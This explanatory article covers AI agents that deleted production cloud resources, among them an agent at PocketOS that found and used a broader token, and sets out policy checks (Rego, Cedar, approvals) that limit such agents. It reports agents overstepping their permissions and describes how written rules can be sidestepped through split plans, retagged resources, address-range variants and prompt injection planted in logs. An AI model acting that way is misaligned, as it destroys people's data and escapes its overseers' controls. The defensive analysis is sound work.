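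On Hacker News, one commenter argued that a model can in principle produce any sequence of words, so any failure that no firm engineering control prevents will eventually happen. Another replied that physics also allows a ceiling to disintegrate, yet people sensibly walk under ceilings. Both have a point, and which argument matters more in practice depends on the failure rate multiplied by the number of attempts. Suppose an instruction is good enough that only one in a million of an agent's commands is disastrous. A company whose agents run 10,000 commands a day should then expect a disaster about every 100 days. The instruction is worth having, but the company also needs something that limits the damage when it fails.

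The PocketOS case shows that enforced limits can fail too, because an agent restricted by one credential may be able to read another that allows more. The agent searched for a token, presumably because the credentials it already had did not allow the deletion. To know what an agent can do, an engineer has to add up the permissions of every key in every file the agent can open, including keys that colleagues left there years ago for other purposes.

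### Which controls would have held

Five controls would have prevented these deletions, or made them easy to reverse, whatever the agent decided.

| Control | Cost Explorer | PocketOS | Replit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Missing: broad role, which the agent inherited | Missing: account-wide token | Missing: agent could alter the live database |
| Separate environments | Not public | Present, but the token worked in all of them | Missing; added afterwards |
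| Delayed deletion | Not public | On the dashboard only; added to the API afterwards | No sign of one |
| Isolated backups | Not public | Railway had one that the customer could not reach; PocketOS's own was three months old | Rollback worked |
| Second approver | Normal practice, but skipped; now mandatory | None | None |

Narrow permissions come closest to fully solving the problem. If Kiro's role had allowed it to update the environment but not delete it, the deletion would have failed with an error. The deletion at PocketOS would also have failed if the token had only allowed changes to domains. Broad roles are common because narrow ones take work to maintain. Somebody has to work out what each task needs and change the permissions when the task changes.

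Separate environments protect production only if their credentials are separate too. Railway's environments are meant to keep an action in staging from reaching production. But an account-wide token is valid in both, so a wrong identifier was enough for the agent's action to reach production.

Delayed deletion leaves time to undo a delete command after it goes through. Railway's version marks the volume as deleted and erases it 48 hours later. PocketOS would still have gone down, but Crane could have restored it himself on Friday afternoon. The delay covers volumes and their backups, but it would not help against an agent that logs in to the database and empties the tables, which is closer to what happened to Lemkin. As one commenter on Hacker News pointed out, a customer may also want personal data erased immediately.

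An isolated backup is one that production credentials cannot delete. It also has to be recent. With a copy from the previous night, PocketOS would have lost a day of bookings instead of three months. Several commenters blamed Crane for not keeping such a copy with a second provider, which was the safeguard he had the most control over.

Crane wanted destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as typing the volume's name, or a text message or email. Critics answered that an API call gives the user nowhere to type, and that an agent asked "Are you sure?" will reply yes. They said that requiring two requests, one to prepare the deletion and one to carry it out, would not help either, because the agent would look up the second and send it. One critic wrote, "The fix needs to be permissions rather than ergonomics".

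The critics are right that an agent can get past any confirmation it can type, including the volume's name. Their objection doesn't apply to a confirmation sent to a person's phone, provided the agent can't access the phone's messages. Another commenter had built APIs that respond to a dangerous request with a list of what it would destroy and a code valid only for that change. The code expires if the resources change before it is used. This would deal with outdated approvals, which were the problem with the one-time check in AWS's DNS automation, but it serves as approval only if a person confirms the request.

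A comment posted under the name jeremyccrane proposed involving a person in every deletion. This would defeat much of the purpose of automation, because engineers delete test copies all day. A more workable rule would let programs delete freely in staging and require a person only for production data. Cloud providers already offer a version of this called deletion protection, a setting that an administrator turns on for an important database and that somebody must turn off before any deletion succeeds. However, if the agent's role allows it to change the setting, it can turn the protection off first. A written policy that rejects any plan containing a deletion similarly depends on who can edit the policy.

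### "User error" and "AI error"

Amazon calls its incident user error. In a statement to ABC, Cooper attributed the PocketOS deletion to a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway and admitted almost nothing about his own part. Each party had a reason to prefer its own account. Amazon sells Kiro and, according to Rosner-Uddin's sources, wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. Railway was courting customers who work through agents. Crane had angry customers and had already contacted lawyers. The Amazon employees who spoke to the Financial Times were anonymous, and some Amazon staff already doubted the tools' value.

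"User error" is an accurate but incomplete description. Somebody gave the engineer too broad a role, and somebody left a powerful token in a readable file. A careless script or a tired engineer could have done the same damage with either. But the users' mistakes were about access, and software then chose the destructive action. The phrase also omits that the risk of a role may depend on who or what holds it. An engineer may hold excessive permissions for years without harm because she never considers deleting the environment. Railway says that a person hesitates before a bad command while an agent calls the next tool. That is plausible, but Railway offers no measurements. Amazon told the Financial Times it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no error rates to support this.

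AWS's advice to customers is more demanding than Amazon's post. AWS's *Why you should develop a correction of error (COE)* describes how the company reviews its failures by asking "why" about five times. If the answer is human error, the reviewer should ask why the error was possible, since this may point to missing checks. AWS's *REL12-BP02 Perform post-incident analysis* calls it bad practice to identify only human errors without adding training or automation that could prevent them.

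Applied to Cost Explorer, the method might run as follows. The service failed because its environment was gone. The environment was gone because Kiro deleted it. Kiro could delete it because it worked with an engineer's role, which was broader than anyone expected. Nobody caught this in time because no second person had to approve the change. The next question would be why engineers could hand a production change to an agent without that approval. "User error" doesn't answer that question, but Amazon's remedy, mandatory peer review, does address the missing check. A company that believed one engineer had merely slipped would have had little reason to require peer review of everyone.

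The explanation "AI error" has the opposite gap. It accounts for the choice to delete but leaves out everything that allowed the deletion to take effect, including the token, the API without a delay and the old backup. It also wrongly suggests that the repair is a better model. Crane stressed that he was already using the most capable model available to him, with explicit safety rules. A later model may well guess less often, but no customer can quickly verify that it will never again mistake production for staging. PocketOS could have replaced its token in an afternoon.

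The two descriptions are compatible. Each deletion required both a bad choice by the agent and a permission that allowed it, so removing either would have prevented the deletion. Engineers should usually fix the permission first, since they control it and can test the result, but they need both descriptions to record what happened.

In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four high-severity failures in a week. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that one involved inaccurate advice that an AI agent had taken from an old internal wiki, and that Amazon then gave people a larger role. Fortune (2026) cites internal documents, seen by CNBC and the Financial Times, that originally named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". According to CNBC, that reference was deleted before the staff meeting about the failures. Amazon says that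 only one of the incidents involved AI, and that the cause was a user error whose effects its systems failed to contain. A company that records every such failure as user error loses the data it needs to find out whether its agents make more mistakes than its engineers do.

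## Checking an agent's Terraform plan against written policy

The agent at PocketOS sent its deletion straight to the cloud provider. If an agent has to propose its changes through Terraform instead, another program can check the whole proposal before anything is changed. Policy as code means writing security or compliance rules as a program that accepts or rejects a proposed change. Open Policy Agent (OPA), a widely used open source tool, evaluates rules written in the language Rego. OPA's tutorial *Terraform* suggests using such checks to approve routine changes automatically and reduce the burden of peer review. No second engineer then checks those changes for problems the rules don't cover.

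### One plan and four rules

Suppose the online shop's agent receives two tickets. A security scan has found that the orders database is unencrypted, and an outside firm's reporting tool cannot connect to it. The agent turns on the encryption setting in the Terraform files and adds a firewall rule that opens port 5432, the usual port for PostgreSQL. Each edit addresses its ticket, but Terraform can set encryption on this type of database only when creating it. Applying the change would therefore delete the production database and replace it with an empty, encrypted one. The firewall rule would also allow connections from any internet address.

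Terraform can export its plan as JSON, a text format that programs can read. Here is a shortened version, to which the shop's pipeline has added a record of backups:

```json
{
  "plan": {
    "resource_changes": [
      {
        "address": "aws_security_group_rule.reports",
        "type": "aws_security_group_rule",
        "change": {
          "actions": ["create"],
          "before": null,
          "after": {
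            "type": "ingress",
            "from_port": 5432,
            "to_port": 5432,
            "cidr_blocks": ["0.0.0.0/0"]
          }
        }
      },
      {
        "address": "aws_db_instance.orders",
        "type": "aws_db_instance",
        "change": {
          "actions": ["delete", "create"],
          "before": {"storage_encrypted": false, "tags": {"env": "production"}},
          "after": {"storage_encrypted": true, "tags": {"env": "production"}}
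        }
      }
    ]
  },
  "backups": {
    "aws_db_instance.orders": {"age_hours": 9, "restore_tested": false}
  }
}
```

A replacement appears as a deletion and a creation of the same resource. The notation `0.0.0.0/0` stands for every IPv4 address (the older and still common kind of internet address). These four rules are enough to examine the plan:

```rego
package shop.plan

stateful := {"aws_db_instance", "aws_ebs_volume"}

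# 1. No database port open to the internet
deny contains "public database port" if {
    some r in input.plan.resource_changes
    r.type == "aws_security_group_rule"
    r.change.after.type == "ingress"
    r.change.after.from_port <= 5432
    r.change.after.to_port >= 5432
    "0.0.0.0/0" in r.change.after.cidr_blocks
}

# 2. No deletion of production resources that store data
deny contains "deletes production data" if {
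    some r in input.plan.resource_changes
    r.type in stateful
    "delete" in r.change.actions
    r.change.before.tags.env == "production"
}

# 3. A recent, tested backup before any change to stored data
deny contains "no recent tested backup" if {
    some r in input.plan.resource_changes
    r.type in stateful
    some action in r.change.actions
    action in {"update", "delete"}
    not backup_ok(r.address)
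}

backup_ok(address) if {
    input.backups[address].age_hours <= 24
    input.backups[address].restore_tested
}

# 4. At most five resources changed per plan
deny contains "too many changes" if {
    changed := [r | some r in input.plan.resource_changes
                    r.change.actions != ["no-op"]]
    count(changed) > 5
}
```

OPA looks for a resource `r` that makes every line of a rule true. If it finds one, it adds the rule's message to the `deny` list.

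| Rule | Condition | Value in the input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The resource is a firewall rule | `aws_security_group_rule` | True |
| 1 | It concerns incoming traffic | `ingress` | True |
| 1 | Its port range includes 5432 | 5432 to 5432 | True |
| 1 | It admits every address | `0.0.0.0/0` | True, so OPA adds the message |
| 2 | The resource stores data | `aws_db_instance` | True |
| 2 | The actions include a deletion | `delete`, `create` | True |
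| 2 | The existing resource is in production | `production` | True, so OPA adds the message |
| 3 | The plan updates or deletes stored data | `delete` | True |
| 3 | No backup is both recent and tested | 9 hours old, never restored | True, so OPA adds the message |
| 4 | More than five resources change | 2 | False, no message |

The pipeline rejects the plan with three messages. None comes from Rule 4, because two changes are too few to trigger it, even though one of them would have deleted every order the shop had taken.

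The agent can read the messages and try again. It could open the port only to the reporting firm's address and build an encrypted copy of the database from a backup while the old one keeps running. That plan only creates resources, so it passes. Deleting the old database later would need an exception to rule 2, which should come from a person.

### What the rules miss

The rules compare text, but the same firewall opening can be written in several ways. If an agent listed `0.0.0.0/1` and `128.0.0.0/1`, which each cover half of all IPv4 addresses, rule 1 would find no match. Rule 1 would also miss an opening to all IPv6 addresses, or one written inside an `aws_security_group` resource, the form OPA's tutorial uses in another example. An agent that revises its plan until the error message goes away may end up with one of these variants without intending to evade the rule.

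Some facts in a plan also come from whoever wrote the plan. Rule 2 relies on a tag that reads "production". An agent could change the tag to "staging" in one plan and delete the database in the next, and both plans would pass rule 2. OPA's tutorial has a rule that rejects a firewall group if its description contains "HTTP", but the plan's author could reword the description to avoid it. A safer version of rule 2 would look up the environment in a list that the agent cannot edit.

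Missing information is harder to notice. Some values don't exist until Terraform applies the plan, according to OPA's documentation. If the permitted address range comes from a resource that Terraform has yet to create, the plan has no value for `cidr_blocks`, so the last line of rule 1 cannot be true and OPA adds no message. HashiCorp, which makes Terraform, says in *Defining OPA Policies* that its hosted service, HCP Terraform, counts an empty list of messages as a pass. Under rule 3, by contrast, a missing backup record makes `backup_ok` fail, and OPA rejects the plan. Rule 1 needs a companion rule that rejects any firewall rule whose address range is still unknown.

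OPA's main example instead estimates a plan's blast radius with a score. Deleting a server adds 10 points, and deleting an auto-scaling group (a set of servers that grows and shrinks with demand) adds 100. Creating a server adds 1 point, and creating a group adds 10. A plan passes if it scores below 30 and doesn't change permissions. The tutorial's first plan creates one group and one server and scores 11. Its larger plan creates three groups and one server, so it scores 31 and fails.

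The tutorial's policy would give the shop's plan a score of zero and approve it, because the policy assigns no weight to databases or firewall rules. Open Policy Agent offers the example as a lesson in writing rules, not as a policy to copy into production, but any policy can develop the same gap when a team starts using a new type of resource. Rejecting every resource type that nobody has reviewed closes the gap.

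### Where a check can sit

The rules above run in the pipeline before deployment, so they can check the whole plan, including the old and new values, and reject it before anything changes. But Yang and colleagues explain that a provider's command line, programming libraries and web portal all call the same cloud API as tools like Terraform. An agent with cloud credentials can call that API directly, and the pipeline then receives no plan to check.

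A company can also check each request as it reaches the API. Cloud providers do this with permissions, and the large ones let a company set limits that apply to all its accounts. In Kubernetes, the API server can send a request to create, change or delete something to a separate checker, called an admission controller, before accepting it. OPA can serve as this checker. These checks apply equally to scripts, engineers and agents, but they usually handle one request at a time, which makes it harder to write rules about a whole plan or a tested backup. The Kubernetes check also covers only requests to Kubernetes, so an agent with cloud credentials could still delete the disk under a Kubernetes database through the cloud provider's API.

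The remaining place is between the agent and its tools. AWS sells a check of this kind as Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, part of its platform for running agents, which became generally available in March 2026 according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). The agent asks a gateway to call a tool, and the gateway evaluates the request before passing it on. Customers write the policies in Cedar, an open source language that AWS developed. The shop's policy might read:

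```cedar
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"DatabaseTool__resize",
  resource
)
when { context.input.memoryGb <= 32 };
```

This lets an authenticated caller resize a database to at most 32 gigabytes. The shop needs no rule against deletion because Cedar denies any request that no policy permits, as AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* explains. Cedar therefore refuses a request the shop forgot to cover, whereas the four Rego rules would let it through. A policy can also forbid a request, which overrides any permission.

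AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that the check must run outside the agent because a language model does not reliably distinguish commands from data. Text in a tool's response may contain an attacker's instructions, and the model may follow them. AWS advises customers to treat the model as an untrusted actor. It also warns that people who must approve everything tire of it, as Malik found with advice to network engineers.

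The gateway checks only the traffic that passes through it, and it can use only the tool's name, its arguments and the caller's identity. If the shop's agent has a tool called "apply plan" whose only argument is a file number, the gateway cannot check whether the plan in that file would delete a database, so the OPA check would have to run behind that tool.

| Place of the check | What it can examine | Can an agent with direct cloud credentials avoid it? |
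|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | The whole plan, with old and new values | Yes, by calling the cloud API |
| Between agent and tool | The tool, its arguments and the caller | Yes, by calling the cloud API |
| Kubernetes API | Each change to Kubernetes objects | Yes, by changing the machines or disks underneath |
| Cloud API | Each request, whoever sends it | No, as long as the limits cover those credentials |

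PocketOS's agent used a token it had found in a file, so neither a plan check nor a gateway would have stopped it. A company that relies on either should keep cloud credentials in the pipeline or the gateway and give the agent none. Some commercial agents use temporary permissions for each action, which reduces the risk. Even checks at the cloud API would miss some destructive actions, because an agent that can log in to a database can empty its tables without sending the cloud provider a request.

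Since June 2026, AWS policies can include checks for harmful content and sensitive information, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026). These checks return confidence scores, so they are estimates, unlike a fixed limit of 32 gigabytes. AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* list two later additions. In September, AWS let customers run their own function before each tool call, and that function can block the call. In November, it added organisation-wide limits on who can reach AgentCore resources such as gateways. These limits protect the gateway but not the database behind it, which needs its own limits.

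In December, AWS released a public preview of Greenlight. According to TechRadar's *'It's truly unlike anything else out there today'* (2026), Greenlight infers rules from a company's own data and can recommend changes to how agents operate. Someone still has to confirm that the company wants each inferred rule.

### What mathematical checking of policies can prove

AWS chose Cedar partly because the language has no loops and stores nothing between requests. A program can therefore translate a set of policies into formulas and prove statements about every possible request, whereas testing would cover only some. AWS runs this analysis when a customer attaches policies to a gateway.

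Policy analysis finds mistakes that are easy to overlook. In AWS's examples, one policy permits refunds for customers whose tier is both Gold and Platinum, a condition no customer can meet, and another permits bulk discounts on every order because it covers orders of at least 100 items as well as orders of fewer than 100. The analysis can also compare two versions of a policy. In one example, a policy refuses discounts on limited-edition products, and an editor limits that refusal to orders of more than 200 items. An order for 73 limited-edition items, which the old policy refused, now gets the discount, even though the new text is longer and looks stricter. Such a comparison would be valuable wherever an agent can propose edits to the policy that governs it.

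The proof covers what the policy permits, which may differ from what its author wanted. In an example from AWS's introduction to Cedar, the stated requirement is a refund of "$500 or less", but the policy permits only amounts below 500, so it refuses a refund of exactly $500. The policy doesn't contradict itself, and no analysis of the policy alone could detect the error. The same limit applies when AWS's software uses a language model to translate a plain-English rule into Cedar. The analysis can reject a nonsensical translation, but a person has to notice a sensible one that differs in meaning from the original rule.

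### Why a limit on each change is not enough

Suppose the shop runs 100 web servers and needs 60 of them for its evening traffic. A policy lets the agent remove up to 20% of the running servers in one change, and the agent has a ticket to reduce costs. Its first change removes 20 servers and leaves 80. The second removes 16 and leaves 64. Twenty per cent of 64 is 12.8, which the tool rounds to 13, so the third change removes 13 and leaves 51. That change causes an outage, even though all three followed the policy.

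After *n* such changes, about 100 × 0.8ⁿ servers remain, so the rule sets no useful lower limit. A stricter percentage only delays the outage. At 5% per change, the shop would drop below 60 servers after ten or eleven changes, which an agent might make within minutes. OPA's scoring example has the same weakness, since the plan that failed with 31 points would pass if split into two plans of 11 and 20.

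Spacelift, which sells software for managing Terraform, says it caps plans at 50 changes because large plans are hard to review. The cap helps human reviewers, who can read a small plan properly. But if no person reviews the plans, splitting a large one into five smaller ones doesn't reduce the risk.

A cumulative limit also counts earlier changes. Let *R* be the number of servers removed in the past 24 hours and *r* the number the agent now wants to remove. The rule *R* + *r* ≤ 20 would have blocked the second change. But removals drop out of the count after 24 hours, so the agent could still cut the shop to 80 servers on Monday, 60 on Tuesday and 40 on Wednesday. The rule also ignores servers that crash. If 25 of the 100 servers have crashed, removing the permitted 20 leaves 55.

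The shop therefore also needs to check the live state. If *H* is the number of currently healthy servers, the rule is *H* − *r* ≥ 60. By itself, this rule would let the agent remove 40 servers at once and leave no spare for the next crash, so the shop should keep both limits and probably set the minimum above 60. Microsoft's gateway was already short of capacity in this way before its outage.

Two agents can still break both rules together. Suppose the shop has 75 healthy servers and has removed none that day, and each agent asks to remove 10. The checker calculates for each request that 65 would remain, so it approves both, and the shop is left with 55. To prevent this, the checker has to reserve the servers when it approves a change, so that the next request starts from 65. An outdated check of this kind also caused the AWS outage.

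A Terraform plan does not normally contain *H* or *R*. OPA can use both if the pipeline collects them just before applying the plan. Cedar cannot count past requests because it stores nothing between them. AWS addressed this in August 2026 with temporal policies, written in a new open source language named Dogwood. *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), the announcement as reprinted by HKU SPACE, points out that a tool call that is safe by itself may be harmful after certain earlier ones. An agent chooses the order of its steps as it goes, whereas the program's logic fixed that order in older applications.

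According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, a rule can require an earlier event, such as a successful backup, and can count matching events or add up their values within a period of time, so it could total the servers removed. However, the rule considers only events from the same session, and the customer's software generates the session's identifier. If the shop starts a new session for every ticket, three tickets can take it from 100 servers to 51. Two agents in separate sessions don't share a count either, and the count would miss crashes because a crash is not a tool call. The shop needs one counter for the whole group of servers, regardless of what removes them. AgentCore can run a customer-written function before a tool call, and that function could check the counter.

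An engineer can also fix the steps and their order in advance, in a workflow that the agent only starts. AgentCore has supported this since October. A workflow for removing servers could remove five, wait, measure the error rate and continue only if it has not risen. AWS objects that fixed workflows by themselves defeat the purpose of using a language model. But the shop would lose little by using one for an operation as familiar as removing servers, since the agent would still decide whether removal is the right response.

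### When the checker fails

A checker can have bugs of its own. On 4 October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline for about six hours. *More details about the October 4 outage* (2021), by Santosh Janardhan, who ran infrastructure at the company now called Meta, explains the cause. During routine maintenance, engineers issued a command to assess the capacity of the backbone, the network that links Meta's data centres. The command took down every connection in the backbone. Meta's audit tool was designed to stop such commands, but a bug in the tool let this one through.

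Meta's DNS servers were designed to withdraw their own network routes automatically if they could not reach the data centres, since that normally indicates a faulty connection at one site. When all of them lost contact at once, they all withdrew their routes, and the rest of the internet could no longer find Meta's services. The failure also broke the internal tools that engineers would have used to investigate, so Meta had to send people to the data centres, where physical security slowed them down.

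Meta's failure did not involve AI, but an agent that relies on a policy check could fail the same way. Meta needed a second barrier that did not depend on the audit tool, such as a limit on how much of the backbone one command could affect. Suppose a check misses one dangerous command in 100. Adding a second check with the same miss rate reduces that to one in 10,000, but only if the two fail independently. If both use the same faulty rule, the second will miss the same commands as the first.

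Policy bugs often produce no error. OPA's scoring example is supposed to reject every change to permissions by looking for resources of type `aws_iam`. Terraform's names for AWS permission resource types are longer, such as `aws_iam_role`, so the rule never matches one and would let through a plan that gave the agent administrator rights.

A correct policy may also not be enforced. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* explains that a customer can set either a single policy or the entire policy engine to record what it would have done without blocking anything. The engine's setting takes precedence, so if the engine is set only to record, the gateway blocks nothing even when every policy is set to enforce.

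A team can use the recording mode to try out a new rule on real traffic. AWS reports how many decisions the rule would have changed, and treats a steady zero as a sign that enforcing it will not block current traffic. A rule that can never match, like the one for `aws_iam`, also produces a steady zero. To tell these cases apart, the team can keep a few plans that the policy must reject, such as the shop's, and submit them after every change to the policy or the checker. If one passes, the pipeline should stop all deployments.

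Administrators must also decide what happens when the checker does not respond. Kubernetes lets them accept or reject requests in that case. Accepting requests lets them through unchecked during an outage, when an agent is likely to be making the most changes, but rejecting them may block the repair. It is sensible to reject the agent's requests and give a few engineers separate, closely logged access.

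### A policy-bounded system for data pipelines

Companies also use agents to manage data pipelines, which collect data from many sources, clean it and deliver it to analysts. *Governing Cloud Data Pipelines with Agentic AI* (Kirubakaran, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which whatever agents propose must pass a policy check before it runs.

The system has four agents. One watches for delays and failures, and another proposes changes to computing resources and schedules. A third looks for schema drift, a change in a data source's format such as a removed column. The last chooses how to recover from a failure, by replaying data, rolling back or recomputing part of the result. The language models propose actions but may not write executable code. A policy engine checks the proposals against rules on cost, access, compliance and recovery, and approved actions run through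 fixed interfaces. The system logs the outcomes, and the agents use them in later decisions.

Kirubakaran and colleagues tested a prototype on public data, including New York taxi trips and a standard database benchmark. They changed data formats mid-run, delayed or withheld input, and made other workloads compete for the same machines. They compared the prototype with pipelines that had fixed resources, preset retries and people to handle the remaining faults. The prototype cut average recovery time by about 45%, cost by about 25% and manual interventions by more than 70%. Most of the remaining interventions were policy updates or approvals.

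The comparison favored the agents. Kirubakaran and colleagues switched off autoscaling, the ordinary automation that adds and removes machines with demand, to isolate the agents' effect. But this credits the agents with any saving that autoscaling alone would have made, and much of the 25% may come from simply releasing idle machines. They argue that ordinary autoscaling ignores how fresh the data is and who depends on it, which is plausible, but they needed to include autoscaling in the comparison to test this. The recovery times have a similar problem, because any automatic response can beat a process that waits for a person, and the experiment didn't compare the agents with scripted repairs.

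The evidence that the policy check made the agents safe is weaker still. Kirubakaran and colleagues say the system kept to its policies, but they don't report how many proposals the check rejected, how many it should have rejected, or what the agents would have done without it. If the agents never proposed anything dangerous, the check was never tested. The rules presumably also had the same weaknesses as the shop's rules, since a proposal to replay the wrong data can still satisfy every written policy.

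The paper also reports that switching between the GPT, Claude and Gemini model families mainly affected speed and wordiness, because the same policies limited every decision. But a model still chooses among the actions a policy allows. One model might roll back where another replays, and both may comply even though only one may be right. The paper doesn't break down results by model, so it's unclear how often this happened.

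The results suggest that agents limited to a short list of actions can handle three common kinds of fault faster than people using fixed retries can. They don't extend to agents that write their own commands, to naturally occurring faults, or to months of operation, which Kirubakaran and colleagues say they did not measure. A stronger experiment would inject the same faults with the policy check on and off, include ordinary autoscaling and scripted repairs, and count how many harmful proposals each version carried out.

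## The AWS and Microsoft operations agents: permissions, approvals and unattended action

AWS and Microsoft both sell operations agents that investigate faults in a customer's infrastructure and can repair some of them. By December 2026, AWS had renamed AWS DevOps Agent to AWS Ops Agent. Microsoft's product is Azure SRE Agent, named after site reliability engineering, the work of keeping services running. The AWS agent waits for a person to approve each change to a customer's account, while Microsoft lets customers turn off the approval step.

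### How the AWS agent got write access

During the preview, AWS advised customers to give the agent read-only permissions. The agent became generally available on 30 March 2026, according to AWS's *Document history*, and at first it could still only investigate. After an alarm, it compares measurements, logs and recent deployments to find the cause, then writes a mitigation plan with steps to resolve the incident, check the result and reverse the change if necessary. At that stage, an engineer had to carry out the plan.

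The AWS agent's built-in tools could open tickets and support cases but could not change anything else. AWS listed this restriction among its protections against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a model will read, such as a log entry. A model that followed such instructions could do little damage with these tools. Customers could also connect their own tools, but AWS left it to them to ensure that these were read-only.

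A customer could also pass the agent's plan to a more powerful program. AWS describes on its developer blog software that waits for a finished mitigation plan, extracts the steps and queues them for Kiro, the coding agent from the Cost Explorer incident. Kiro then works unattended on the customer's application and infrastructure files. The first agent's permissions stay read-only, so an auditor who checked only those would miss what the two agents can do together. Whether a person approves the result depends on the customer's deployment pipeline.

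| Date in 2026 | Change to the AWS agent |
|---|---|
| 30 March | General availability, with investigation and recommendations |
| 7 May | AWS documents a limit on which permissions the agent can use, even if the customer grants more |
| 27 July | Proposed repairs appear in the investigation itself |
| 25 August | Directed actions, which change the customer's AWS accounts after approval |
| 20 November | Expanded directed actions in outside services, including GitHub and PagerDuty |
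| 2 December | Mitigation plans that run one stage at a time, with instructions for stopping and rolling back |

AWS advertises that customers and partners who used the agent in preview reported resolving incidents up to 75% faster. InfoQ (2026) repeats this figure, along with AWS's claim that the agent finds root causes with 94% accuracy. The 75% figure is a best case and comes from user reports, not a controlled comparison. Because the preview agent could not repair anything, it could save 75% of the time mainly in incidents where diagnosis, including the wait for somebody to start it, took at least three quarters of the total. At 94% accuracy, about one plan in 17 would still start from the wrong cause.

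### One approved change

Directed actions are operations that a person explicitly asks the agent to perform. Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, tested the feature three days after its release, using a demonstration that AWS provides. An application had lost its connection to the internet because its network lacked a route, an entry that determines where traffic goes. The repair went as follows:

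1. Takayama registered an elevated role, which sets the most the agent can ever do in the account. He also switched on directed actions, since AWS's *What's new* lists changes to resources as disabled by default.
2. The agent investigated the fault and wrote a plan that included the operation `CreateRoute`.
3. He asked the agent in a chat to carry out the plan. The agent prepared the request, paused and showed him a prompt for approval.
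4. He pressed "Approve". According to AWS's *ApprovalAction*, such a decision can carry identifiers for the request and the paused call, so that the service resumes the right one.
5. AWS issued temporary credentials with a session policy, an extra set of limits that applies only to those credentials. This one covered only the approved operation and resource.
6. The agent added the route. Takayama found it in the AWS console and saw that the application had recovered.

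When an operator approves an action, CloudTrail, the AWS log of requests to its services, attributes both the approval and the action to that operator. The agent also keeps a journal of its reasoning steps and actions. AWS says the agent cannot modify entries after recording them, which makes it harder for an attacker to have the agent hide what it did.

A single repair in a prepared demonstration is enough to show the procedure but not how often the agent proposes the right change.

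### What the temporary credentials allow

AWS supplies a ready-made policy for the elevated role, *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy*. It allows every operation on every resource, except in nine services that manage identities, accounts and credentials, where it allows just a few read-only operations. Under this policy alone, the agent could delete any database in the account. AWS describes the role as a ceiling on the agent's permissions and relies on the session policy to restrict them much further.

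Let *R* be the set of operations that the role's policy allows, and *S* the set that the session policy allows. Let *O* be the set that the customer's organisation-wide limits permit. AWS calls these limits service control policies, and they apply to every account in the organisation except the one that manages it. The agent's effective permission *E* is the intersection of the three sets:

*E* = *R* ∩ *S* ∩ *O*

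An operation succeeds only if it belongs to all three. Suppose Takayama's company banned changes outside Europe, and he approved one new route:

| Operation | In *R*? | In *S*? | In *O*? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the approved route in Europe | Yes | Yes | Yes | Runs |
| Open a database's firewall in Europe | Yes | No | Yes | Blocked |
| Create an administrator account | No | No | Yes | Blocked |
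| Add an approved route in Brazil | Yes | Yes | No | Blocked |

Takayama ran into the second case. He had removed a firewall rule to cut an application off from its database, and the agent's plan contained the operation that would restore the rule. The role allowed this operation, but AWS builds each session policy from its own list of supported operations, and this one was missing, so the policy blocked a legitimate repair. The list contains only operations, not the addresses in a request, so it can't be used to allow a firewall opening for one application server while blocking an opening to the whole internet. A check on the whole plan, like the one for the online shop, could have made that distinction.

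The formula covers only the credentials that AWS issues for the action, not any other key that the agent finds in a file, as the agent at PocketOS did.

A session policy also typically specifies an operation and a resource without fixing every value in the request. Credentials for adding a route to one routing table may therefore permit adding a different route to the same table. The operator then depends on AWS's software to send exactly the request he approved.

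Some operations are off limits even if the role allows them and the operator approves. According to Takayama's summary of AWS's documentation, these include deleting virtual machines, storage buckets, tables, functions and stacks (groups of resources built together), which operators should do with their own credentials. The agent also refuses to alter permissions boundaries, which cap what a role can do, because they constrain the agent itself. It also refuses any operation that passes a role to another service. Without that rule, an agent could start a virtual machine with an administrator's role and run its commands there.

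The ban on deletion would probably have stopped a request like Kiro's to delete and recreate an environment, but it may miss losses from ordinary settings changes. For example, a storage bucket can have a rule that erases files after a certain age, and setting that age to one day destroys most of an archive without a request to delete the bucket. To prevent this, AWS would have to keep such operations off its list. AWS describes the ban as a guardrail that the agent enforces on its own operations. A customer who wants a second barrier can write a narrower policy for the elevated role that leaves out deletions, so that the cloud's permission system blocks them too.

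### What an approval leaves open

An engineer can easily undo the new route by removing it. The agent may not be able to, because removing a route is a deletion, which AWS's guardrail or list of operations may exclude. The mitigation plans of December 2026 allow for both rollback and manual steps, so a plan can include the removal either way. The operator should find out whether the agent can remove the route before approving the change, because a reversal that needs an engineer takes longer than one the agent can start immediately.

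An approval can also go out of date. If the agent proposes a route at 2:10 and the operator approves it at 2:40, a colleague may have repaired the network in the meantime. The approval identifies the request but doesn't record the network's state when the agent proposed it. AWS rejects `CreateRoute` if the table already has a route to the same destination, but `ReplaceRoute` would overwrite the colleague's repair. An agent that reads the table again just before acting would catch most of these cases, but not a change made between that read and the action.

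Prompt injection becomes more serious once the agent can make changes. For customers who enable directed actions, operator approval replaces much of the protection that read-only tools provided. But the operator often judges a proposal by the agent's explanation, and a false log entry can influence both the proposal and the explanation. For example, an attacker could plant log messages that blame an outage on a security setting. The agent may then propose switching the setting off and cite those messages as evidence. To detect this, the operator has to check a data source the attacker could not write to, such as the provider's own measurements.

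Takayama both requested and approved the change, which does not satisfy a rule that a second person must approve. Amazon made such a rule mandatory for its own production access after the Cost Explorer incident. A customer with this rule needs a separate step for the second approval. The customer also needs to control who may approve changes, because anyone with that right can use the elevated role through the agent. In November 2026, AWS added access profiles, which assign roles to groups and individual users of the agent's web application.

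The formula for *E* applies only to AWS accounts, because session policies are an AWS mechanism. In GitHub, the agent's actions are limited by the permissions of the GitHub connection. A file change there can still reach production if the deployment pipeline installs every accepted edit. The operator would then approve a few lines of text without seeing what the pipeline will do with them.

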